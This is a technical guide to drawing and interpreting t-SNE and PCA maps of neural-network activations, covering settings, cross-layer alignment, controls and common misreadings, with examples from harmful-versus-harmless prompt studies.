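Some language models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named these "massive activations", and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates the definition: the largest value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations occupy a few fixed dimensions, such as 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, and appear at particular tokens, including the first token and some full stops and line breaks. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that a start-of-text token in first position always has them.

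These values barely depend on the prompt. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), once a massive activation appears, its token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction across the following layers and different inputs.

They can still distort an average. Suppose the first token of every prompt has a value of 1,000 in one dimension, where all other tokens are near zero. The average in that dimension is then 71 for a 14-token prompt and 50 for a 20-token prompt. This gap of 21 adds about 460 to the squared distance between the two prompts. If the averages differ by 0.1 in each of 4,096 other dimensions, those dimensions add a total of only 41. The map would then arrange the prompts mostly by length. Noël avoided this by leaving the start-of-text token out of the averages.

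The size of the largest activations differs greatly between models. Li and Subramani found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, a very small number of principal components accounted for 95% of the variance. A PCA map of such a layer may show little besides the outliers, and two models' maps may differ mainly because only one model has them.

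A common remedy is to standardise each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the inputs. Devbunova did this, as did Zhou and colleagues. However, standardising makes mostly noisy dimensions count as much as informative ones, so it is worth checking whether the result holds without it.

Activation vectors also tend to grow longer with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. t-SNE cancels a change in overall scale, but raw distances at layer 5 and layer 30 are not comparable. Dividing each vector by its length solves this but also hides any real difference in length between conditions.

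Many models apply a similar rescaling, called normalisation, before each block of computation and once more before the output. Activations taken before this step keep their original size, while those taken after it are closer to what the next block receives. Either can be reasonable, but the whole series should use the same one. Some software returns the last layer after normalisation and all the others before it, which can cause a sudden change in the final map unrelated to what the network learned.

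Such details are worth reporting in full. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure. All of them fit its description, but they differed in choices such as which tokens to drop and which layers to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the final score, roughly ten times as much as the choice of model.

### How many inputs

Sixteen pairs give 32 points, which is too few for a perplexity of 40 because perplexity can't exceed the number of other points, in this case 31. The studies in this report that drew maps used at least 200 prompts. If the difference is expected to affect most inputs, a few hundred prompts per condition is a sensible start.

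The variety of the tasks matters as much as their number, because adding tasks helps a lot when they bring new framings but little when they all share one. In Noël's experiment, where every task had the same framing, a single task gave almost exactly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99. In another study, where the prompts varied in form, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14.

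### Controls to collect at the same time

The control networks should process the same inputs, with the same layers, tokens and scaling, as the networks under comparison.

Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed shows how much t-SNE maps vary when nothing of interest has changed. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, compared ordinary image classifiers with ones modelled on the branches of nerve cells. They trained each type from five seeds and ran t-SNE ten times on each trained network, using 2,000 test images and a perplexity of 50. With this design, researchers can separate variation between networks from variation between t-SNE runs.

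Changing the seed can change a network's behaviour, so the researcher has to check the outputs. When Chavlis and Poirazi presented the training images one class at a time, the five ordinary networks averaged 28.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, so some of them clearly behaved differently from others.

Several networks known to differ from the original to varying degrees are more useful than one. Comparing the original with copies that differ from it on 1%, 5% and 20% of requests shows roughly how large a difference must be before it is visible in the maps.

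When a network separates groups of inputs before training, as the untrained digit network does, the separation comes from the inputs themselves. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B through training, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The two groups were already easy to separate near the start of training, with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rewording the test prompts lowered this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but the score for prompts about violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The score at the start of training fell to near chance only when each harmless prompt was an edited copy of a harmful one with the same sentence structure.

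**Shuffled labels.** Recolouring the dots at random shows how much pattern a viewer sees in noise. With matched pairs, a fair test keeps the pairs intact and swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. Noël applied this test to a published score that takes the best result over all layers. Directions computed from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the published values, because the best result from many layers is high even by chance.

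*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Such a rule uses only the text, so it needs no network and takes minutes to test. If it separates the conditions as well as the activations do, the inputs need more work before anyone makes t-SNE plots.

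## Drawing maps that can be compared across layers and networks

Two t-SNE maps can look different because the activations differ, or because the algorithm started from different positions or stopped too early. A fair comparison therefore needs carefully chosen settings for each map and a way to relate positions on one map to positions on another, which t-SNE does not provide by itself.

### Settings for a single map

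Reducing the activations to about 50 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE saves time and usually changes the map little. But if the condition accounts for only a small share of the variance, PCA may discard it, and the map will then show no separation. Rerunning t-SNE with 200 components, or without PCA, shows whether this has happened. Fifty components may also keep 95% of the variance at one layer and 60% at another, so it helps to report the share kept at each layer.

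**Perplexity.** If the perplexity is too small, t-SNE makes clusters out of noise. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. At perplexity 30, the points spread out evenly, as they should. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) reports a similar effect on simulated noisy circles. A perplexity of 40 best preserved the neighbourhoods in the noisy data, but 80 best preserved those in the data without the noise. Of the two values, only 80 separated the circles.

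If the perplexity is too large, small groups disappear. Suppose a sample contains 15 prompts with a hidden trigger and the perplexity is 50. t-SNE then treats roughly 35 points from outside the group as neighbours of each of these prompts, which can pull the group into a nearby cluster. When the perplexity equals the number of points, the map is usually a shapeless blob, according to *Automatic Selection of t-SNE Perplexity* (2017).

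The right perplexity also depends on the sample size. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but when the clusters had 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. One rule of thumb for large samples is to set perplexity to 1% of the sample size, which gives 100 for 10,000 inputs. For 600 prompts it gives only 6, so an ordinary value such as 30 makes more sense.

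t-SNE's final loss can't be used to choose the best perplexity because it typically falls as perplexity rises. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) proposes a score that flags dots where the map is discontinuous. The highest scores drop quickly as perplexity increases and then level off, and the paper recommends a perplexity near the point where they start to level off. Maps being compared should use the same perplexity for every layer and network, and the main result should still hold when that perplexity is halved and when it is doubled.

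**Starting positions.** The loss barely depends on the arrangement of distant clusters, so the starting positions determine much of the overall layout. *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (Kobak and Linderman, 2021) shows this with 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle. t-SNE produced a knot from a random start, but a circle when the first two principal components were used as the starting positions.

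They also mapped three large collections of biological cells and compared each full map with maps of random subsamples. The correlations between the coordinates were only 0.29, 0.33 and 0.06 with random starts, but 0.95, 0.98 and 0.92 with PCA starts.

The starting coordinates need to be tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, or t-SNE may converge badly. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the software needs a fixed rule for choosing it. Otherwise one layer's map may be a mirror image of the next.

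**Learning rate.** The learning rate controls how far the dots move at each step. Many programs have used a default of 200, which is too low for large samples and can break one continuous cluster into fragments. A common rule is to use $n/12$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, whenever that exceeds 200. This gives a rate of 1,000 for 12,000 inputs. The Python library scikit-learn defines the gradient differently, so the equivalent rate is $n/48$.

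A run that stops too early leaves clusters that look pinched, almost like lines or single points. Wattenberg and colleagues saw these shapes in runs stopped after 10 to 120 steps. They used 5,000 steps for most of their small examples, but no single number suits every dataset. A simple test is to run another 1,000 steps and see whether the layout changes.

On some data, t-SNE gives a different map on every run. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped points along a knotted loop at perplexity 2, two of five runs produced a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At perplexity 50, all five runs agreed apart from rotations and reflections. Starting from a PCA layout removes most of this variation, but it also hides how much the map depends on the starting positions, so a few runs from random positions are still worthwhile.

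Choosing which t-SNE run to publish can bias a comparison. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) describes running t-SNE three times and selecting plots for low final loss, well-preserved neighbourhoods and visual appeal, which it calls standard practice. With three runs for each of two networks, a researcher has nine pairs of maps to choose from and could easily pick the most similar pair. It is safer to fix a selection rule in advance, such as taking the run with the lowest final loss, and to publish the other runs in an appendix.

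### Why separate maps have no common axes

A t-SNE map has no fixed orientation, so a class that sits at the top left of one layer's map and at the bottom right of the next has not necessarily moved.

Rotating one map to match the other solves only part of the problem, because the clusters can also appear in a different order. Ten clusters in a ring have 181,440 possible orders, counting rotated and mirrored rings as the same. t-SNE may produce a different order at each layer, and no rotation can turn one order into another. Rauber and colleagues rejected this kind of alignment for their maps of hidden layers because it cannot undo such large rearrangements.

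Clusters can change places between maps even when every layer uses the same random seed. In *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016) created ten clusters of 200 points in 100 dimensions. They then made a series of ten datasets by repeatedly moving every point 10% closer to the centre of its cluster. The clusters changed places from map to map, even though every map started from the same random positions and the clusters in the data had only become tighter.

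### Giving a series of maps a shared layout

Starting each map from the previous layer's map helps keep the dots in place, but it can also make them move when the activations haven't changed. Rauber, Falcão and Telea gave t-SNE 100 copies of the same activations and started each map from the previous one. The maps still seemed to evolve, because each run continued the unfinished optimisation. At the 50th map, after 50,000 steps, the dots were still moving slowly. In a real series, a reader could easily mistake this movement for the network refining its classes with depth.

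For their four-layer digit network, Rauber and colleagues instead made one map of the first hidden layer and started every layer's map from it, so no later layer benefits from more optimisation than another. The clusters stayed in similar places across the layers, and some became more compact.

However, the dots can still move from their starting positions during the run. If the starting map is spread out, distant dots also affect one another so little that t-SNE may never correct a bad arrangement. Shrinking the starting map to a tiny size helps prevent this.

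A shared PCA can also provide the starting map. *Intensity Profile Projection* (2023), which studies networks of interactions that change over time, averages the covariance matrices from all time steps and starts every t-SNE map from the leading components of the average, so the maps are roughly aligned. Applying this method to a neural network requires layers of equal width, as in the residual stream of a language model.

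#### Dynamic t-SNE

Dynamic t-SNE, which Rauber, Falcão and Telea introduced, fits all the maps at once and penalises movement between them:

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C[t] + \frac{\lambda}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\|y_i[t] - y_i[t+1]\big\|^2$$

Here $C[t]$ is the ordinary t-SNE loss for map $t$, and $y_i[t]$ is the position of input $i$ on that map. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty, and larger values let the dots move less between maps. In the experiment with ten tightening clusters, $\lambda = 0.1$ kept each cluster in a similar position while it became more compact. The method took about as long as fitting the maps separately.

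The penalty biases the maps towards gradual change, though, because it squares each distance. One move of 10 units adds 100 to the penalty, while five moves of 2 units add only 20. If a class separates suddenly at layer 12, spreading the change over neighbouring layers reduces the penalty. Rauber, Falcão and Telea note that clear separation in later maps can induce better separation in earlier ones. A dynamic t-SNE series is therefore poor evidence of the layer at which conditions first separate.

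They recommend comparing the maps at $\lambda = 0$ with those at a low value. *Dynamic Word Embeddings* (2017) instead gradually lowers $\lambda$ towards zero during the optimisation, to avoid favouring smooth movement in its maps of word vectors over time.

Two variants of t-SNE make different compromises. *Index t-SNE* (2021) adds a term that attracts new points to similar points on an earlier map. The term doubles the memory and the computation per step, but the method converges in fewer steps, so the total computation is about the same. It still has trouble with datasets of very different densities. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) explains that Joint t-SNE preserves only the neighbourhoods that remain similar from one dataset to the next.

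The same paper describes measures that compare how much each point changes in the original space with how far its dot moves on the map. Layers don't share coordinates, but a researcher can count how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours change between layers. If a dot moves far on the map while these neighbours stay the same, the movement probably comes from t-SNE.

#### M-PHATE

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduces M-PHATE, which draws one map of a whole training run instead of separate maps. Each dot is a hidden unit at one epoch, rather than an input. M-PHATE represents each unit by its standardised activations on a fixed set of inputs, so units from every layer share the same axes. It links similar units within an epoch, links each unit to itself at other epochs, and lays out the whole graph together.

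On a digit network with three layers of 64 units, the map preserved 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within an epoch, while ordinary t-SNE preserved 6%. The two methods kept each unit close to its own versions from nearby epochs about equally well, at 95% and 96% respectively.

M-PHATE can show how training organises the units, but not where harmful and harmless prompts lie. Plotting the inputs as dots instead would require coordinates that match across the series, as they do across epochs of one network but not across layers made of different units.

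#### Linear projections

Linear methods separate clusters less well than t-SNE, but their axes have a fixed meaning. The Grand Tour is an animation that slowly rotates a two-dimensional view through every possible angle of the data. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) applies it to neural networks, including how they change during training. An ordinary linear projection cannot lengthen distances, so if a dot jumps between epochs while the view stays fixed, the activations changed by at least as much. In the article, the network seemed to learn the digits 1 and 7 almost discontinuously, after epochs 14 and 21.

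However, the reader has to watch an animation, and any single frame can place unrelated clusters on top of each other. Hoyt and Owen narrowed the search with directions computed from individual classes.

The simplest option is to fit one PCA to all the groups together, as Zhou and colleagues did for harmful and benign prompts before the reasoning and before the answer. All the dots then share the same axes, so the distances between group centres are comparable. The distance between the harmful and benign centres also grew in the other two models they mapped, from 18.63 before the reasoning to 49.61 before the answer in R1-Llama-8B, and from 15.22 to 64.06 in GPT-oss-20B.

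These distances are comparable only within a model, because different models have different activation spaces. The map also shows only two components, so it would understate the separation between harmful and benign prompts before the reasoning if they differed at that stage mainly along a third direction.

### Fitting two networks together or apart

A researcher can fit one map to both networks' activations or a separate map to each. A joint map makes sense only if each coordinate of the activation vectors means roughly the same thing in both networks.

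It is usually reasonable to assume that most units play the same role in a model and its fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and often changes them only slightly. Heavy fine-tuning could break this correspondence. An easy check is to take the original model's vector for each input and find the nearest vector among the copy's activations. If that vector usually belongs to the same input, the two models share coordinates well enough for a joint map.

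Even then, a joint t-SNE map can be a poor choice. Each prompt appears twice, and a dot's nearest neighbour will often be the same prompt's dot from the other model, which reveals little about how either model groups the prompts. Joint PCA avoids this problem because it does not depend on nearest neighbours. Another option is to map the original model alone, then place each of the copy's dots at the median position of its ten nearest neighbours among the original's activations. However, this method positions even dots that are unlike any of the original's, so a cluster that exists only in the copy will land on or between the original's clusters.

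Independently trained networks generally do not share coordinates, even if they have the same design and training data, because a new random seed can put a feature in a different unit. If the layers differ in width, their activations also have different numbers of dimensions. Reducing both networks' activations to 50 principal components gives the vectors the same number of dimensions but does not make them comparable, because the third component in one network may correspond to the fifth in the other, or to none.

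These networks need separate maps, with the dots matched by input. The researcher can start each input's dot at the same position in both maps or use dynamic t-SNE on the pair. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) presents a tool for comparing different networks through aligned maps of this kind.

But alignment can make two maps look more alike than the networks are, so the maps of the control networks need the same alignment.

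### A network with rotated activations

An invented example shows how a joint map can mislead. At one layer of network A, each prompt has two activations. Harmful prompts centre on $(10, 1)$ and harmless ones on $(10, -1)$, with individual prompts scattered by about 0.5. Network B has the same activations rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, so its harmful prompts centre on $(-1, 10)$ and its harmless ones on $(1, 10)$.

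The next layer can undo this rotation. Write $R$ for the rotation matrix. If network A multiplies its activations by weights $W$, network B can use the weights $WR^\top$ instead. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix,

$$(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx$$

If everything after this point is also the same, the two networks give identical outputs for every input.

Separate t-SNE maps look the same too. A rotation $R$ preserves every distance, so $\|Rx_i - Rx_j\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$, and t-SNE computes the same neighbour probabilities for both networks. It then draws the same map if it starts from the same positions. Starting positions computed with PCA also match, apart from the arbitrary signs of the components.

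A joint map depends on distances between the networks as well:

| Group centres | Distance | Distance after centring each network |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless, same network | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmful in A, harmful in B | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| Harmless in A, harmless in B | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| Harmful in A, harmless in B | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Harmless in A, harmful in B | 15.6 | 1.4 |

Without centring, almost every dot's nearest neighbours come from the same network. The joint map can therefore show two clouds, one per network, each split into harmful and harmless prompts. A reader might conclude that the networks work differently, even though they behave identically.

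Subtracting each network's average activation, called centring, brings the clouds together but leaves the rotation, so network A's harmful prompts are now equally close to both of network B's groups. If the rotation were a half-turn, network B's harmful prompts would land exactly on network A's harmless ones, as if network B had confused the two.

If a network's activations cannot be negative, not every rotation is possible, but the units in a layer can still be reordered. Reordering also preserves all distances, and the next layer can compensate by reordering its weights. Two networks can therefore behave identically and still form separate clouds on a joint map. Similarity scores such as CKA avoid this problem because rotations and reorderings do not change them.

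### What the figure has to report

*Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* reports most of what a reader needs to repeat its maps: 500 samples per class, perplexity 30, 5,000 steps, a learning rate of 750, a PCA start and cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. A comparison of networks also has to state which steps the maps share. A caption for the compressed chatbot might read:

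> The maps show residual-stream activations at the last prompt token in layers 8, 16 and 24, for the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in both models. We standardised each dimension, then fitted 50 principal components separately for each model and layer, which kept 68–81% of the variance. We ran t-SNE separately for each map in openTSNE 1.0, with Euclidean distance, perplexity 30, learning rate 200 and 2,000 steps, the first 250 with exaggeration 12. All maps start from the original model's layer-8 map, shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.0001. We repeated this ten times, each with a new random seed for that first map. The figure shows the run with the lowest total KL divergence, and the appendix shows the other nine runs, the maps at perplexities 15 and 60, and the control networks.

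## Common misreadings of the finished map

A t-SNE map can mislead even if the researcher chose sensible settings and reported them all. Readers tend to treat the size of a cluster, the gap between two clusters and the position of an isolated point as measurements. The t-SNE loss mainly rewards keeping near neighbours together, so all three can be badly wrong even on a map that keeps those neighbours together well.

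### Cluster size and the distance between clusters

Two clusters can look equally large on a t-SNE map when one is really ten times as wide as the other. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson) shows this with two Gaussian clusters that already lie in a plane, so dimension reduction did not cause the distortion. t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to density, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. If the activations for harmful prompts are tightly packed in one network and scattered in another, the two maps may show patches of the same size.

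Another of their examples, in 50 dimensions, placed a tight group of 75 points inside a cloud of another 75 points 50 times as wide. At perplexity 30, the map correctly put the small group inside the large one but made it far too big. At perplexity 50, the outer points formed a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data.

The distance between clusters is no more reliable. In the example with three clusters, where one pair was five times as far apart as another, low perplexities made all three look equally distant. Differences between large distances have almost no effect on a t-SNE map. So if the cluster of borderline prompts sits closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one, that doesn't show that the network treats borderline prompts as more like harmful ones.

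Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, measured how well people read these features. Sixty participants used a lasso tool to select clusters on maps of eight datasets, drawn with twelve methods. Precision was the share of selected dots that belonged to the right cluster. Averaged over all the methods, it was 32% for finding the cluster nearest to a highlighted one and 29% for finding the densest cluster. Switching to PCA did not solve the problem, since its precision for the nearest cluster was 39%. UMAP had the highest, at 44%.

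### How strongly the clusters separate

Bergam and colleagues proved that a wide gap between two colours cannot support the conclusion that the network separates the conditions strongly. Given a dataset divided into two or more clusters of at least two points each, and any fraction, such as 1%, there is an "impostor" dataset whose average silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. t-SNE has exactly the same stationary maps for both datasets at every perplexity. A stationary map is one where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent could stop there.

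The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't affect t-SNE. Suppose points in the same cluster are all 1 apart and points in different clusters are all 3 apart. Each point's silhouette score is the difference between these distances divided by the larger one, or $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, which lowers the score to 0.04.

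The copy of single-cell data that Bergam and colleagues ran through UMAP was an impostor of this kind. Their t-SNE maps of the 2,638 original cells and the copy were almost indistinguishable.

An impostor of $n$ points may need up to $n-1$ dimensions. Activations often have that many, since 600 prompts need at most 599 dimensions and the residual stream of many language models has 4,096. The theorem does not show that real networks produce impostors, but they realistically could, because noise spread over many dimensions has nearly the same effect as adding a constant.

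An impostor also keeps all the distances in their original order, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. A classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label would therefore do equally well on both datasets. This means the theorem casts more doubt on claims about how strongly clusters separate than on claims that they separate at all.

Researchers often use t-SNE to judge how well classes separate, particularly when explaining a trained classifier. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, consider both methods unsuitable for this task. They say the maps can show how much the classes mix but exaggerate the distances between them. They consider PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all pairwise distances, more suitable.

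Their review covers 136 papers on visual analytics, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and almost none reported settings such as perplexity. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who regularly make such maps. Three said they used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

How much misuse they found depends on which tasks they considered suitable for each method. By the same standard, about half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also misuses. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and also found that misinterpretations of projections were common.

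### Clusters that are not in the data

t-SNE can also draw clusters where the data have none, as it did at perplexity 2 with 500 points of pure noise. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong explain how this happens by adding one new input to a finished map. They freeze all the other dots and calculate the loss for every position where the new dot could go. At a low perplexity, this loss has many small valleys. As the input moves steadily through the original space, its dot gets stuck in one valley and then jumps to another. Dots collect in the valleys and form small clusters in arbitrary places.

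A different kind of jump makes overlapping clusters look separate. Liu, Ma and Zhong drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians and moved a new input in a straight line from one centre to the other. Near the midpoint, the loss for placing the input's dot on the map had two widely separated minima, one beside each cluster, and the dot jumped from one to the other as the input moved from 47% to 48% of the way. A gap on the map can therefore appear where the original space has none. A request that is hard for a chatbot to classify could land firmly among the harmful prompts or the harmless ones, and two networks could appear to separate the prompts equally clearly when only one does.

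The t-SNE loss also allows many different maps of the same data. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) studies data that look the same in every direction, such as a round Gaussian cloud. If a map starts with a symmetry that matches one in the data, gradient descent preserves it. Different symmetries lead to different stationary maps, some of which contain false clusters. The result that there are infinitely many stationary maps depends on two conjectures that the paper does not prove. It also does not show that an ordinary run, which starts without any exact symmetry, would end at one of these maps.

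t-SNE is least stable when the points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two stationary maps with the same number of dots, however different, there are two datasets that could produce them and whose squared distances agree as closely as one likes. In a demonstration with 200 points, they kept all the squared distances within 1% of one another and obtained strikingly different maps. The theorem holds at any perplexity, but it needs inputs constructed for the purpose. It does not imply that tiny changes to well-separated data would rearrange a map.

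Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if the points are exactly the same distance apart, the map with the lowest loss puts every dot in the same place. They prove a similar result for large numbers of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming one fixed bandwidth for all points instead of a perplexity. In that case, the lowest-loss map puts nearly all the dots in a tiny ball, and most of them sit very close to a dot whose original point was far away. Plotting software that scales the axes to fit the dots would hide this collapse, so the range of the coordinates is worth checking.

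### Clusters that the map misses

t-SNE maps can also fail to show real clusters. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives five examples, in datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points. In each dataset, high neighbour similarities were mostly between points in the same cluster, but the t-SNE map showed no major clusters, only many small fragments or a single ball.

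Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 on the three smallest datasets, but the maps still didn't show the clusters. Two other optimisation algorithms, one of which sets the learning rate automatically, usually reached a lower loss but produced no better maps. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly even though its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. On these datasets, then, minimising the loss favours maps that hide the clusters. This is less of a concern for a map of a few hundred prompts, where a perplexity of 30 covers a much larger share of each cluster.

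#### How one point can hide two clusters

Adding a single point to a small dataset may also make its clusters disappear from the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the mean of all the others. The new map no longer showed the two clusters, while a PCA plot barely changed.

The attack works because the middle of a high-dimensional dataset usually contains no points but is close to all of them. If 400 points all lie at a squared distance of 1 from one another, their mean lies at a squared distance of about 0.5 from each. A point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of all the others and takes a large share of their neighbour probabilities. This leaves less probability for members of the same cluster, which weakens the pull that holds each cluster together.

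The accompanying theorem covers only a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its probability to its nearest neighbour. It compares a dataset whose points are all equally far apart, which has a silhouette score of 0, with one that has two equal clusters and a score of about 0.42. Adding a point at the mean of each dataset gives t-SNE exactly the same stationary maps for both. For ordinary perplexities the evidence is experimental, and the attack still worked on datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

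Bergam and colleagues tested 2,225 BBC news articles covering five topics, using vectors from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 points, made by averaging cluster centres with randomly chosen articles, so that each point linked articles that belonged in different clusters. This halved the map's silhouette score.

A neutral or nearly empty prompt might happen to lie close to the mean of the activation dataset. Researchers can easily check for this by counting how often each input appears among the other inputs' nearest neighbours. If one input is a neighbour of nearly all the others, they can redraw the map without it.

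### Outliers

An extreme outlier in the original space can look ordinary on a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and all the other points by the largest distance among those other points, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. They prove that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on any stationary map of a large dataset, whatever the perplexity and whatever the data, however extreme the outlier is in the original space.

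There is a limit to how far a dot can be from the others, because even the most isolated point is still pulled towards its neighbours. If its dot were too far away, that pull would be stronger than the push from all the other dots, and gradient descent would move it back.

In practice the ratio was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers appeared among the other dots. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 records of financial activity with 30 variables each, including 50 fraudulent records. The fraudulent records were outliers in the original data, and PCA kept most of them separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. In the test with BBC articles, adding 1,100 outliers left the map's topic clusters intact, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that a third of the data were outliers.

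Liu, Ma and Zhong found that a map of a network's activations can make cluster membership look much more certain than it is. They took an image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it both CIFAR-10 images and pictures of textures, which belong to none of those classes. Some of the textures appeared inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles, although in the original space they resembled both the CIFAR-10 images and the other textures.

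Jeon and colleagues conclude the opposite, that t-SNE is suited to identifying outliers. They cite a user study by Xia and colleagues in which participants saw one highlighted dot and had to select the cluster it belonged to. Participants' precision with t-SNE was 85%. But the highlighted points all belonged to clusters and were chosen because they lay near a boundary in the original space. The study shows that t-SNE often keeps borderline members with their cluster. It did not test whether people can spot a point that belongs to no cluster.

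The theorem and the fraud example are much more direct evidence about distant outliers, and both count against t-SNE. When looking for a handful of prompts that a network processes abnormally, it is safer to use distances in the original space, or at least to draw a PCA plot as well.

### When the clusters are likely to be real

There is also good reason to trust t-SNE with clusters. In the study by Xia and colleagues, participants picked out the clusters on an uncoloured t-SNE map with 85% precision and 85% recall (the share of each true cluster's points that they found). Only UMAP did better, at 89% for both. The average precision across all twelve methods was 69%.

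These results probably overstate somewhat how well t-SNE works. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one method's projection. They also told 20 other people the number and sizes of the classes and let them choose the best perplexity for each dataset, help that someone exploring an unfamiliar network doesn't have.

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that clusters contract during early exaggeration if every pair of points in a cluster has a high enough neighbour probability. Their theorem does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, although this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

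Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap for round, well-separated clusters. They call a cluster fully visible if its dots are at most half as far from one another as from any dot outside it. With high probability, early exaggeration makes every cluster visible if the data meet these conditions for some number $\gamma$ and some squared distance $b$ for each cluster:

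- No two points in the cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within $b$.
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $(1 + \gamma \log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' $b$.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.

For example, with 600 points and $\gamma = 0.1$, squared distances must be at least $0.91b$ within a cluster and at least $1.64b$ between clusters. Points in different clusters must therefore be at least about $1.28\sqrt{b}$ apart. The theorem itself applies to sufficiently large datasets.

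The guarantee does not require the clusters to be far apart. For Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions that is 10, while two points from the same cluster are typically 141 apart. Even if the centres were 30 apart, points from different clusters would be only about 145 apart, or 2% further. The guarantee is compatible with the result about impostors because t-SNE finds clusters partly by magnifying small differences in distance.

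Real data rarely meet the conditions for these guarantees. Yang and colleagues tested both guarantees on synthetic shapes and real datasets, and every dataset violated the conditions. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters broke Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. The separation condition of Arora and colleagues failed for every value of $\gamma$ that Yang and colleagues tried. t-SNE often draws good maps of digits anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The guarantees are encouraging for maps of real activations, but they don't prove that those maps are correct.

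The proofs also describe the map only at the end of early exaggeration. Li and Mossel point out that the proofs use an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas software usually fixes it at 12. In their experiments, the map changed a great deal after exaggeration ended. A proof that real clusters will appear on the map also does not show that every cluster on the map is real.

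### Scores for unreliable dots

Liu, Ma and Zhong turned their analysis of jumping dots into two scores. Neither needs to know the classes.

The perturbation score shows how far a dot moves when its input changes moderately. The method shifts the input along the main directions of variation in the data, keeps the other dots fixed and finds the dot's new best position each time. A high score means such a change could send the dot to another cluster, so its apparent membership is doubtful. The singularity score measures the response to an infinitesimal change. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the dot. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a tiny change can move the dot a long way. High singularity scores scattered over the whole map suggest false small clusters, and the score also helps in choosing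 the perplexity.

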